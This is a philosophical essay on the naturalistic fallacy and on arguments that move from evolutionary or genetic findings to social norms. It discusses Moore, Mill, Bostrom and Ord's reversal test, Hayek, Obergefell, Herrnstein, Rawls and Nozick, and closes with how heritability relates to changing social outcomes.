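Ten years before Moore's book, the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, attacked the same tradition without any theory about the word "good". The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* calls his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, "the classic case against social Darwinism". Huxley accepted that the moral sentiments had probably evolved, but said the immoral sentiments had evolved too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said, so learning where our good and bad tendencies came from gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones.

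Huxley blamed part of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". He argued that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Moore later used the same example of a cooling earth.

Huxley then argued that success in the struggle for existence takes ruthless self-assertion, while virtue takes self-restraint and help for others. He told his audience that society therefore makes moral progress by checking natural selection at every step, "combating" the process that produced us rather than imitating it. The Spectator objected the same month that moral laws are as much a product of evolution as the falcon's wing, and that by "combating" Huxley could only mean "modifying". The American philosopher John Dewey made a related point in an 1898 essay, also called *Evolution and Ethics*, noting that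 even in the lecture Huxley used expressions that softened the opposition between ethics and evolution.

The critics were right about the second half of the lecture. Selection favours many traits we admire, such as parents' devotion to their children, so Huxley was wrong to claim that virtue and success in the struggle for existence are opposed "in all respects". But his remark about the thief and the philanthropist doesn't depend on that claim. If both tendencies are natural, a person can't work out which to combat by asking which is natural. The remark is therefore enough to defeat the inference from "evolved" to "good", and it also defeats the inference from "evolved" to "bad".

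### Did Moore assume what he had to prove?

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's argument begs the question. A philosopher who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will also believe that the meanings of the words settle whether pleasant things are good. Moore denies this in his second premise, which only someone who already rejects the definition has a reason to accept. Frankena concluded that nobody can use the charge of fallacy to settle the dispute, because the charge is justified only after someone has shown by other means that the definition is wrong. Moore had taken as his motto Bishop Butler's remark that everything is what it is, and not another thing. Frankena pointed out that if the motto rules out defining "good", it rules out defining anything.

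Moore could answer that "Pleasure is good" doesn't look like "Pleasure is pleasure", or even like "A bachelor is an unmarried man". But a correct definition may not look correct at first. A child who can tell circles from ovals may be surprised to hear that every point on a circle is the same distance from the centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the usual reply on Moore's behalf, which is that the child will come to see that she meant this by "circle" all along, while nothing like that happens with "good". Even people who become convinced that only pleasure is good still think someone could intelligibly deny it. This reply is respectable but gives Moore less than he wanted because, as Sinclair points out, it creates only a presumption against such definitions. Our sense that the question is open might be an illusion.

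The most influential objection since the 1970s is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Water is H2O, but "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and people who understood the word "water" could once have wondered whether it was an element. In the same way, goodness might be some natural property, such as being pleasant, even though "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning. Moore overlooked this possibility because he took the meaning of a word to be the thing it stands for. If the objection is sound, his argument shows something about our concepts but nothing about what goodness is.

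Moore's defenders doubt that goodness is like water. Derek Parfit argued that our concept of water has a gap that chemists filled, because water is whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves. He argued that the concept of goodness has no such gap. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a distant planet where a different natural property governs how people use "good". If those people called an act good and we called it bad, we would seem to disagree with them. But if "good" worked like "water", we would only be talking about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports no consensus on any of this.

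Even if Moore's argument against naturalism fails, arguments from biology to society gain little. Chemists had to do experiments to find out that water is H2O, and a philosopher who holds that goodness is identical with some natural property likewise has to give grounds for the claim. A geneticist's finding about incomes doesn't provide them. In *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, Arthur Prior held that Moore had not disproved naturalism in ethics but had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists' reasoning, which seems right. Someone may define "good" as "more evolved", but then "More evolved conduct is good" is trivially true, and he can't also present it as a discovery about how to live.

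### A watch that keeps bad time

Moore was concerned with things that are good in themselves, but more often we call something good of its kind, as Peter Geach pointed out in 1956. The standards for a good knife come from what a knife is, and they differ from the standards for a good nurse. Alasdair MacIntyre used this point in *After Virtue* (1981) to argue that if a watch keeps bad time, it follows that it is a bad watch. The premise is descriptive and the conclusion is evaluative, but the inference is valid because understanding the word "watch" requires knowing what watches are for. It is therefore hardly an open question whether a watch that loses an hour a day is a bad one.

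MacIntyre thought that people in the Aristotelian tradition had understood "human being" in the same way. To be human was to have a purpose and to fill certain roles, such as member of a family, citizen or soldier. Facts about how a person filled those roles showed whether he was a good human being. On MacIntyre's account, modern philosophers find a gap between "is" and "ought" because they have given up this idea of a human being.

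Unlike watches, people have no maker as far as biology is concerned, so Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) starts from plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, whether or not anyone has a use for it. An owl that cannot see in the dark is also defective, given how owls live. Human beings live by cooperating over long periods, which requires relying on one another's word. Foot concluded that a person who breaks promises without good reason has a defect too, in the will. This is a better answer than Searle's definition to William Godwin, who denied that promises bind, because Foot could reply that Godwin knew what promises were but had overlooked what human beings need them for.

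The argument from function is the best case for finding norms in nature, and part of it is correct. "This is a bad watch" does follow from the facts about the watch, given what "watch" means. But it does not follow that anyone ought to do anything about it. A timer that keeps perfect time is a good timer even if it is attached to a bomb and we hope it fails. Foot thought that this worry does not arise for human goodness, because acting on good reasons is part of being a good human being, so it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to be one. But much then depends on who describes the human way of life. Aristotle's description included natural slaves. "She neglects the house, so she is a bad wife" would once have seemed as solid as the inference about the watch. It does follow if keeping house is part of what "wife" means, but that leaves open whether anyone should have to be a wife in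 that sense.

Evolutionary biology may seem able to settle the description, since biologists often speak of functions. On a common account, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because hearts spread through past generations by pumping. By this standard, which depends on evolutionary history and not on anyone's purposes or tastes, a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning.

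But functions of this kind are poor guides to conduct. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills its cubs, which makes the mothers ready to breed again sooner. If selection favoured the habit for that reason, a lion that spares the cubs is failing to perform a function. Similarly, if selection favoured violence towards rivals among our male ancestors, a gentle man might have a faulty mechanism that works properly in a bully, but nobody would conclude that the gentle man needs treatment. Selection preserves traits that led to more descendants in past environments, even if those traits make the creature miserable.

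Foot knew this, and warned her readers not to confuse her use of "function" with the one in evolutionary biology. She was asking what part a feature plays in the life of a flourishing creature of that kind, not how the feature spread. That protects her from the example of the lion, but it also means that someone has to judge which human lives are flourishing, because evolutionary findings can't settle that. Moore had found the same difficulty with health in his chapter on *Naturalistic Ethics*. If "healthy" only means "normal", Shakespeare's talent was unhealthy, and Moore complained of recent books that called genius a disease in order to suggest that nobody should encourage it. But if it means something good, a doctor who calls a state healthy has already made a value judgment.

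### How the phrase reached biologists

Some of the confusion over the phrase began with Moore. Sinclair finds at least three theses in the book that could be called the "naturalistic fallacy", and Moore later called what he had said there "a mass of confusions". He conceded that he had used "fallacy" in an extended and perhaps improper sense, since he applied it to a false belief as well as to the bad reasoning that may lead to it. PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, a guide to the literature, distinguishes a claim about concepts, a claim about properties, and the inference from "is" to "ought", although the last is Hume's subject rather than Moore's.

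The popular meaning also has some basis in Moore's book. Just before discussing Spencer, Moore says that it is "certainly fallacious" to argue that a thing is good because it is natural. His most famous example was evolutionary, so readers interested in biology could easily take the phrase as a name for what was wrong with Spencer, especially since it contains the word "naturalistic". Ruse recalls that philosophers used to treat evolutionary ethics as "the philosophical equivalent of a bad smell". He explains the objection to it first as Moore's fallacy and then as a breach of Hume's distinction, as if the two were the same. Thompson similarly writes of the naturalistic fallacy "in either form".

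By the 1970s biologists who studied behaviour had a practical use for such a phrase. The eugenics movement had made people suspicious of anyone who connected biology with social policy, and a scientist who reported that aggression had evolved could expect to be accused of excusing it. He could reply that the accusation relied on the naturalistic fallacy. Edward O. Wilson, the founder of sociobiology, used the phrase in this way in 1975. People have also used it to keep biologists out of ethics. Teehan and diCarlo (2004), in *On the Naturalistic Fallacy*, take the phrase to mean deriving values from facts, and they cite the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould as someone who set limits on what evolutionary studies could contribute to morality. Critics have also accused evolutionary psychologists of committing the fallacy. The Hedgehog Review's *Science and Moral Life* (2013) makes this charge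 against Steven Pinker and Jonathan Haidt, for trying to reduce ethics to natural selection and genetic programming.

In 2003 the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Anne Clark and the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that evolutionary psychologists misunderstand the fallacy and use it to cut off legitimate ethical discussion. They are right about the logic, because people who discuss the ethics of a finding usually also assume a norm. If a study shows that a common way of raising children harms them, it would be absurd to reply that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is", because everyone already accepts that we ought not to harm children.

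The psychologists they criticize have a reply. In *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), which the three cite, Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer argued that rape is either an adaptation or a by-product of men's evolved sexuality. They invoked the naturalistic fallacy against readers who would take this as an excuse. The phrase was right in its popular sense, because those readers would be inferring "acceptable" from "evolved" without any further premise. Thornhill and Palmer also discussed what should be done. They assumed that rape ought to be prevented and proposed ways to prevent it, such as teaching young men about their evolved impulses. Other scientists can say that they would rather leave the implications to people trained in ethics, as a chemist can decline to set the legal limit for lead in drinking water without evading anything.

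But the reply works only against a critic who has made the crude inference. Another critic might accept that an evolutionary explanation of rape implies nothing about whether it is acceptable, but still worry that jurors who hear that an impulse evolved will think a defendant less able to resist it and therefore less to blame. That argument has a normative premise, that people deserve less blame for acting on impulses they find hard to resist, and a factual premise about what jurors will believe. Either may be false, but Wilson, Dietrich and Clark are right that a scientist who answers "naturalistic fallacy" has addressed neither.

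They also suggested that the discussion would go better if researchers showed how ethical behaviour evolves, as well as unethical behaviour. This might well calm an audience that has heard mostly about violence and infidelity, but it would not change the logic. Having evolved does not justify a tendency to share food any more than it justifies a tendency to steal it.

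## The unstated premises: natural, unavoidable, long-standing, deserved

Anyone who defends an existing arrangement with a scientific finding needs a bridge premise, because neither logic nor the meaning of "good" lets us infer from the finding alone that the arrangement is good. People commonly assume one of four such premises: that natural things are good, that nobody has a duty to change what nobody can change, that whatever has lasted a long time should continue, or that people deserve what their abilities bring them. A speaker who has to give up one of these often moves to another without noticing, so each needs its own test.

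Suppose researchers have shown that people in every society rank one another, and someone uses this to defend the large differences in pay and rank in her country.

### Natural

She might have this argument in mind:

1. Ranking one another is natural for human beings.
2. Whatever is natural for human beings is good.
3. Therefore ranking one another is good.

The argument is valid, so we have to ask whether the bridge premise is true, which depends on what "natural" means. In *Nature*, published in 1874, the year after his death, John Stuart Mill found two main senses. In the wide sense, nature is everything that happens, together with its causes. Human actions are then as natural as anything else, and it is pointless to advise people to follow nature. Someone who swallows poison conforms to the laws of nature as much as someone who eats dinner. In this sense of "natural", the bridge premise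 implies that everything people do is good, including abolishing ranks.

In the narrow sense, natural things are those that happen without deliberate human action. Mill thought it irrational to follow nature in this sense, because the point of acting is to change what would otherwise happen. People who plough fields or wear clothes are already not following it. He also thought it immoral, since nature does every day "nearly all the things which men are hanged or imprisoned for". Cholera is natural, so if natural things were good, curing it would do harm. Mill added that curing a toothache or putting up an umbrella would then be impious.

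Some of Mill's contemporaries replied that natural evils serve good purposes we cannot see. Mill answered that even if they do, nobody thinks we would serve those purposes by starting an epidemic, so the course of nature still cannot be our model.

A defender could limit the premise to human inclinations, which would exclude cholera. Mill also considered this version, and argued that most virtues come from overcoming instinct. Fear, for example, comes more naturally to people than courage. Some of his evidence was bad (he wrote that "savages are always liars"), but he needed to show only that some natural inclinations are cruel or domineering, which is hard to deny. The defender must then choose which inclinations to trust, and Mill observed that people choose whichever ones suit the conclusion they already want. He suspected that the appeal to nature greatly reassures people who already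 approve of something but seldom persuades anyone else to approve of it.

A more careful premise is that evolution has probably adjusted our traits to suit us. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) accept this for some traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. If larger hearts had been better for us, selection would probably have produced them. But they think the reasoning works only under four conditions. The trait must play the same role now as it did for our distant ancestors and involve the same trade-offs, selection must have had time to find the best value, and whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants must also make our lives go well. A love of sugar doesn't meet these conditions, because it kept people alive when food was scarce but can now give them diabetes. A desire for rank may not meet them either, since it evolved in small bands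 where a leader could own little more than he could carry.

Even if ranking is good, the defender hasn't justified the pay differences in her country. Children naturally learn a language, but not French in particular. Similarly, a general tendency to form ranks is compatible with steep or shallow rankings and with many ways of choosing who ranks highest.

### Unavoidable

The defender may answer that she never called ranks good. She only meant that we are stuck with them:

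1. No society can do away with differences of rank.
2. No society has a duty to do what it cannot do.
3. Therefore no society has a duty to do away with differences of rank.

The bridge premise here applies the principle "ought implies can," which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. If someone can't do a thing, she has no duty to do it. A doctor in Leeds has no duty to treat someone who is now bleeding to death in Lima. Luther rejected the principle, but most people accept something like it.

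In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raised a problem for the principle that "ought" implies "can". He imagined a man who promises at noon to meet a friend at six, then goes to a film at five, knowing that this will make it impossible to arrive in time. By six he can't keep the promise, yet it seems wrong to say that going to the film freed him from his duty. A defender of the principle can reply that he had a duty at noon, broke it at five and now owes his friend an apology. On either view he is to blame for missing the meeting, and a government that sells all its land and then says it can't house anyone is to blame in the same way.

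Where the principle does apply, it removes a duty to change something, but it doesn't make that thing good. Nobody has a duty to abolish death, because nobody can, but that doesn't make death good, and hospitals are still worth funding. To conclude that ranks are good, the defender would need a different premise, that whatever is unavoidable is good, and death is a counterexample. She could argue more plausibly that ranks are not unjust because they are nobody's fault, but that would apply only to the part that nobody could alter. No large country has eliminated murder, yet some have more than ten times the murder rate of others. Similarly, a proof that ranks will always exist would not show how steep they have to be.

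Campaigning for something unavoidable is also odd. Mill remarked that it is pointless to urge people to do what they can't help doing. If social ranks would survive any reform, they need no protection from reformers. Someone who warns that a new law will destroy them evidently thinks they are avoidable.

In ordinary speech, "we can't" often means only that something would be expensive or unpleasant. "Ought implies can" doesn't apply to those cases. A man who can repay a debt only by selling his car can repay it. The defender then needs another argument:

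1. Doing away with differences of rank would cost more than it is worth.
2. No society ought to make a change that costs more than it is worth.
3. Therefore no society ought to do away with differences of rank.

This kind of argument is legitimate and may be sound in many cases. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but it is unclear whether the United States should adopt them, because the costs of switching might exceed the benefits. Bostrom and Ord also warn that people easily exaggerate such costs, which a society usually pays once, while the benefits continue.

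Most people accept the bridge premise about costs, except those who think we must respect certain rights whatever the consequences. But the premise above it is no longer purely descriptive, because somebody has to decide what the change is worth and whose losses to count. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to slave owners, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Abolition was extremely expensive but possible, and an account that listed only the owners' losses would have left out the greater harm slavery did to the people enslaved.

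People often bring findings in genetics into these arguments because they take "heritable" to mean "unavoidable". That is a scientific mistake, since people can often change heritable traits. A defender of the status quo who avoids this mistake would still have to show that the change isn't worth making.

### Long-standing

Perhaps the important fact about ranks is that they are old:

1. Differences of rank have existed in large societies for thousands of years.
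2. Whatever has existed for thousands of years ought to continue.
3. Therefore differences of rank ought to continue.

Slavery also existed for thousands of years, so it is a counterexample to the bridge premise. The most thoughtful defenders of tradition relied on a less crude argument. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke argued that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". On this view, an old institution contains the results of many trials by people who left no record of their reasons. Burke accepted some change, and held that a state with no means of changing cannot preserve itself.

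The economist Friedrich Hayek added a mechanism in the twentieth century. Groups adopt practices for all sorts of reasons, some of them accidental, and groups with useful practices grow and spread. Caldwell, a historian of economic thought, quotes Hayek's description of this as a "process of winnowing and sifting". People may then benefit from rules of property or honesty without anyone knowing how the rules help. In a passage that Reason's *The Moral Glue* quotes, Hayek denied that surviving traditions are necessarily good, any more than cockroaches are. He claimed only that cultural evolution should "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules". Written out, the argument is more modest:

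1. This institution has survived for a long time.
2. An institution that has survived for a long time probably does some good, even if nobody can say what it is.
3. People ought not to abolish something that probably does some good unless they have a strong reason.
4. Therefore people ought not to abolish this institution unless they have a strong reason.

This is a serious argument, and some cases fit it well. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long boiled their maize with lime or ash. This releases a vitamin that the body can't otherwise get from maize, though nobody could have explained that until the twentieth century. Europeans took the plant home without the recipe, and poor people in Italy and Spain who lived on it developed pellagra, which was often fatal. A reformer who had persuaded cooks to give up the lime as a superstition would have caused deaths from the same disease.

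But doctors also bled their patients for some two thousand years, although it helped very few of them and weakened many. A practice's survival is good evidence of its benefits only if people who dropped it would have noticed that they were worse off. Bled patients mostly recovered or died for other reasons, so the effect of bleeding was hard to notice. Survival is also poor evidence if the people harmed had no power to end the practice. Slavery survived partly because slave owners had weapons and courts, so its long history is better evidence of their power than of its benefits. Another weakness, which Hayek admitted, is that the process favours practices that help groups grow, whether or not they make anyone happy.

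*Hayek and the Forces of History* discusses a common objection to Hayek, that his view leaves people with nothing to do but submit to tradition. Hayek didn't think it did. The Cato Institute points out that he favoured experiment and expected substantial changes in traditional sexual morality, because new knowledge had undermined some of the reasons for it. His argument therefore gives old institutions an advantage, but a rule loses that advantage when someone knows why it arose and knows that the reason no longer holds.

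### The reversal test

It is hard to tell whether someone defends an old arrangement because of the evidence in its favour or simply because it exists. Psychologists have found that people often prefer an option merely because it is the existing one, a tendency that Bostrom and Ord call status quo bias when it leads to a mistaken judgment. Their reversal test is meant to detect it. It applies to things that come in amounts, and it has three steps:

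1. Someone thinks that increasing the amount would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If the answer is yes, ask why the present amount should be better than those on either side of it.

The reasoning is that an amount can usually take many values, and few of them are better than all their neighbours. It would be a coincidence if the actual value were one of those few. A person who believes it is should therefore be able to explain why, and if she can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

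In a country that taxes large inheritances at 40 per cent, the government proposes 50 per cent, and an opponent objects that heirs would have to sell family businesses. If she would prefer 30 per cent, she passes the test, because she thinks the present rate is too high and has no special attachment to it. If she says that 30 per cent would also be worse, because schools would lose money, then she believes that 40 is better than the rates around it. She may be able to explain why. Earlier governments may have tried both 30 and 50 and had trouble with each, or any change might cost more in legal fees than it would gain. But if she can only repeat that heirs would suffer from a higher rate and schools from a lower one, she has not shown that 40 is better than either.

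Bostrom and Ord designed the test for a different dispute, about whether it would be good to raise human intelligence by safe genetic means. Many people who think raising it would be bad also think lowering it would be bad. Because these people might appeal to the costs and risks of change, Bostrom and Ord added a second test. In this one, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offer a treatment that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and everyone agrees to take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the contamination. If we should not poison the water to prevent this, then it seems that higher intelligence would be good after all, and that we should have wanted the treatment even without the chemical.

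The tests don't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord think we might reasonably refuse a treatment that would make everyone four inches taller, since doorways, cars and clothes fit people of the present height and nobody would gain much. If we had used growth hormone to prevent a fall in height and the cause of the fall then disappeared, it would be sensible to stop the hormone. They also point out that the tests are limited in arguments about inequality. For a person of average welfare, both a gain and a loss would make society less equal, so in that respect the present level is better than a higher or lower one.

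Burke and Hayek offer the sort of explanation that the reversal test requires, since a long process of selection could have brought an institution close to its best form. Bostrom and Ord's conditions for biological traits apply to institutions with small changes. The institution must still do what it used to do, and whatever helped it survive must also be good for people. A tax rate that a finance minister chose three years ago has not been through such a process of selection.

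### Marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*

The reversal test doesn't apply to same-sex marriage, which is not a matter of amounts, but the history of marriage played a large part in the legal dispute over it. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Constitution requires states to let same-sex couples marry. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the majority was ordering the transformation of an institution that had "formed the basis of human society for millennia", among peoples as far apart as the Aztecs and the Bushmen of the Kalahari. He asked who he and his colleagues thought they were to do this.

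This sounds like the crude argument that old things ought to continue, but Roberts's conclusion was different. He said that the case for same-sex marriage had "undeniable appeal" and that whether it was a good idea "should be of no concern to us", because judges have power to say "what the law is, not what it should be". In an excerpt that the National Constitution Center reprints, he wrote that a state's decision to keep the historic meaning of marriage "can hardly be called irrational", and that the people of each state were free to keep it or to change it. His argument was roughly this:

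1. In every culture throughout history, marriage has been the union of a man and a woman.
2. A state that keeps a definition with such a history is not acting irrationally.
3. The Constitution lets a state keep its definition of marriage unless it is acting irrationally.
4. Therefore the Constitution lets a state keep this definition.

A supporter of same-sex marriage could accept all of this and campaign for it in the state legislature. Roberts also stated his legal norm openly, although the majority rejected it because they thought a fundamental right was at stake. He remarked that plural marriage has deeper historical roots than same-sex marriage, and he plainly wasn't recommending plural marriage. So the dissent fits the pattern only in part, though it would fit fully if a reader took "not irrational" to mean "right", as some people who quoted it may have done.

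But the step from a long past to "not irrational" does rely on history, and it is open to the usual questions. The majority pointed out that laws subordinating wives to their husbands were also old. Georgia's code still provided in 1971 that the husband was head of the family and the wife "subject to him", and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down marriage laws that treated the sexes unequally in the years that followed. Roberts replied that such changes had not changed the core of marriage, but that only helps if the sex of the spouses belongs to the core, which was the point in dispute. He made a better argument when he said the institution had lasted because it gave children a mother and father committed to raising them, since other people can examine that reason. The majority examined a related claim, that same-sex marriage would lead fewer opposite-sex couples to marry, and found that the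 states had shown no basis for it.

Roberts's historical premise was also too strong. An article on OUPblog accuses the dissent of "howlers" and quotes his list of peoples. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that among the Nuer of what is now South Sudan, a woman who could not have children might marry another woman and count as the father of her wife's children. Still, Roberts could have written "almost every culture" without weakening his argument much, because it depends more on a long history than on a universal one.

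### Deserved

In September 1971 Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, published an article called "I.Q." in *The Atlantic*. It contained an argument that Caploe, in *Herrnstein in 'The Atlantic' Predicts American Meritocracy*, reported for the university's student newspaper. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. People inherit differences in mental ability.
2. Success requires those abilities.
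3. Earnings and prestige depend on success.
4. Therefore social standing, which reflects earnings and prestige, will depend to some extent on inherited differences between people.

Herrnstein put each premise as an "if". The premise about success has to mean that people with more ability tend to have more success. If success required only a level of ability that nearly everyone has, inherited differences above that level would not affect anyone's standing. Read this way, the argument is reasonable, and its conclusion is purely descriptive. Herrnstein was predicting how people would come to hold their positions, and someone who thought the result monstrous could accept every step of the argument.

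To turn the forecast into a defence of the result, someone has to add a premise about desert:

5. People deserve whatever standing their abilities bring them, including abilities they inherited.
6. Therefore, to the extent that people's standing depends on inherited abilities, they deserve it.

Herrnstein's syllogism doesn't include this premise, and one of his remarks to Caploe conflicts with it. He thought it ridiculous to give top marks to an idle student with an IQ of 160 while a student with an IQ of 80 worked himself to exhaustion for D's, and he suggested dividing each student's performance by his IQ. If incomes were also supposed to reward effort in this way, standing would be undeserved to the extent that it came from inherited ability. Herrnstein admitted that he didn't know how to apply the idea to society as a whole.

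When he did draw a political lesson, he relied on unavoidability. He told Caploe that he wanted people to realize their political goals were "fighting the nature of the beast". But even if nobody could change the inheritance of ability, people decide how far earnings depend on success, for instance when they vote on taxes. Heavy taxes on high earners would weaken the link in the third line.

Other academics quickly saw how people might use the article. The Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman thought it worth discussing but feared that it would help those who wanted to stop efforts to equalize opportunity. The sociologist Michael Useem complained that Herrnstein treated American society as steadily more open when studies of social mobility showed no such trend. Herrnstein had also gone beyond "to some extent" by writing that Americans had been living with "an inherited stratification of our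 society". *A Public Statement on the Herrnstein Controversy* (Neal, Putnam and colleagues, 1972) quoted those words against him. Hilary Putnam, who later wrote about the word "cruel", was one of the signatories.

### One genetic finding and four policies

Geneticists now have more direct evidence than Herrnstein had. Erik Parens describes some of it in The Hastings Center's *Will Sociogenomics Reduce Social Inequality?*, a review of a book by the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues used DNA from 1.1 million people of European ancestry to build a polygenic score for schooling, which adds up many small genetic associations to predict how long a person will stay in education. About 52 per cent of people in the top quarter of scores finished college, compared with 13 per cent in the bottom quarter. A study by Daniel Belsky and colleagues found that people from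 poor families with high scores often got less schooling than people from richer families with low scores. It also found slightly higher average scores in the richer families. Parens notes that readers can take this as proof either that society wastes talent or that it rewards it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, published in the same year as Herrnstein's article, the philosopher John Rawls held that nobody deserves their natural talents, any more than they deserve to be born into a rich family. To work out fair rules, he asked what people would agree to if they did not know which talents or parents they would have. He thought they would allow inequalities only if these improved the prospects of the worst off. On this view, a surgeon may earn more than a porter if the higher pay brings people into surgery and the poorest patients benefit, but not because she deserves it. If Rawls is right, then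 evidence that genes affect schooling is a reason to design schools and taxes for the benefit of people whose genes put them at a disadvantage.

Quillette's *The Culture War is Coming for Your Genes* objects that this is a non sequitur, because Rawls himself calls the natural distribution of talents "neither just nor unjust", which leaves no injustice for redistribution to correct. But Rawls was judging institutions, not the distribution of talents. A government that sends earthquake relief only to rich districts is unjust, even though the earthquake isn't. The objection is stronger against the writer Freddie deBoer, who argues that people born with disadvantages have a greater claim to deserve help. Even if nobody deserves their natural advantages, it doesn't follow that someone else deserves a share of them. Rawls avoids this mistake because his choice behind a veil of ignorance supplies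 the missing premise, though a critic can reject that premise.

Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard, rejected Rawls's view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Parens summarizes him as saying that taxes take what people deserve, but Nozick's word was "entitled". Someone who finds a winning lottery ticket in a birthday card is entitled to the prize without having done anything to deserve it. For Nozick, people are entitled to what they acquired fairly or received from others who gave it freely, whether or not they deserve the talents that helped them. He asked readers to start from any distribution they thought just, and then to imagine a million people each paying 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argued that no one could complain about the result, because everyone chose to pay. On this premise, the polygenic scores make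 no difference to what the government may tax.

Nozick's view, however, protects a fortune only if its whole history was fair, so it is not a general defence of the status quo. He accepted that past theft and force require compensation, which could mean a great deal of redistribution in a country where settlers took much of the land by force.

Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray proposed different policies again in *The Bell Curve* (1994). They argued that inherited differences in intelligence explained much of American inequality, that many programmes to raise ability had failed, and that the government should end its support for poor women who have babies and make life simpler for people of low ability. Parens points out that Murray, like Rawls, denies that anyone deserves their genes and affirms the equal worth of all people. Murray's disagreement with the left is largely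 about what governments can achieve and what they should attempt, so critics who attack him for believing that the clever deserve to be rich are attacking the wrong premise.

### Harden on genetic luck

Harden's book *The Genetic Lottery* (2021) combines Rawls's premise with recent genetics. She argues that if people saw how much of their success depends on genes they did not choose, they would be more willing to share its rewards. She also urges egalitarians not to base the case for equality on genetic sameness, because new evidence could then undermine it. This advice is sound and follows from the is-ought gap. Her prediction about how people will react is a separate, descriptive claim, and Parens, who shares her politics, doubts it. He says that people have always known that luck matters, and that those with a different idea of justice will interpret the same results in their own way.

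Quillette criticizes her norms from the right. It argues that we give people glasses because bad eyesight is a misfortune, not to narrow the gap with people who see well. Someone who cares about the gap itself could close it by harming the better off. This is an old and good objection to valuing equality for its own sake. It has less force against Rawls's rule, which would never recommend a change that only made people worse off. Quillette adds that no central authority hands out wages, which come from what other people choose to buy. That is partly true, but legislatures make the laws on property, inheritance and tax within which people buy and sell.

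Critics on the left disputed the descriptive premise. Marcus Feldman and Jessica Riskin, who both teach at Stanford, argued in The New York Review of Books that Harden mistakes correlations for causes. They say she cannot explain how a change in one letter of DNA would keep a person in school two days longer, and they think genes and environments affect each other too thoroughly for anyone to separate their contributions. They also note that the three successful programmes she describes, including a British law that kept children at school until sixteen, involved no genetic analysis. Someone can therefore support Harden's policies without accepting her genetics. Even if Feldman and Riskin are right about causes, the outcomes are still unequal, and people still have to decide whether they are fair.

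Harden's 2026 book, *Original Sin*, turns from success to wrongdoing. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, she said that Americans welcome genetic explanations for some traits more than others. Liberals are much more willing than conservatives to accept them for addiction and sexual orientation, while conservatives find them more appealing for school achievement. Part of the reason may be that a genetic explanation seems to excuse the addict but to justify the high earner. If so, people are applying different bridge premises to the same kind of fact.

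The argument from genetic luck is hard to apply consistently. Harden told Mounk that many genes slightly raise the risk of aggression and addiction, and that together they predict such behaviour about as well as a history of childhood abuse does. If a banker doesn't deserve his bonus because he didn't choose the genes that helped him earn it, it seems that a burglar doesn't deserve his sentence either. DeBoer tries to hold people responsible for their crimes but not for their incomes. One could also give up desert in both cases and justify prisons by the crimes they prevent, much as Rawls justifies a surgeon's pay by the patients it helps. Mounk suggested instead that we can rightly be grateful to a generous friend or angry with a cruel one, however they came to be that way. But if so, the burglar can deserve his sentence without having chosen his genes, and the egalitarian argument from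 luck can no longer rely on the bridge premise that people don't deserve what they owe to unchosen genes.

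## What heritability says about changing social outcomes

Heritability doesn't measure how hard a trait is to change. People who take "heritable" to mean "unavoidable" often assume it does, so when they hear that researchers have found a trait to be 60 per cent heritable, they conclude that 60 per cent of it is beyond anyone's control.

### A ratio of variances

Heritability describes differences within a population, not the make-up of any one person. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1982), who was five feet eleven, pointed out in *Biological Determinism* that it would be absurd to say his genes had produced five feet of his height and his food the other eleven inches.

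The calculation starts from variance, which measures how spread out people are. To find it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. In the simplest model, the total is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part, and heritability is the genetic part's share:

> heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Suppose children take a test on which the average score is 100, the genetic variance is 60 and the environmental variance is 40. The table shows how each of two reforms affects heritability. One improves every school equally, so that every child gains ten points. The other makes the children's environments more alike without changing the average.

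| | Average score | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reform | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Every child gains ten points | 110 | 60 | 40 | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 |
| Environments become more alike | 100 | 60 | 10 | 60 ÷ 70 = 0.86 |

The first reform helps everyone and leaves heritability unchanged, because each child stays the same distance from the average. The second reduces inequality and raises heritability, because genetic differences now account for a larger share of a smaller total variation. It would be a mistake to take the rise to 0.86 as a sign that reform had become hopeless, since a successful reform caused it.

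In rich countries, genetic differences account for roughly 80 per cent of the variation in height among people of the same generation, yet Dutch men are now nearly 20 centimetres taller on average than in the mid-nineteenth century.

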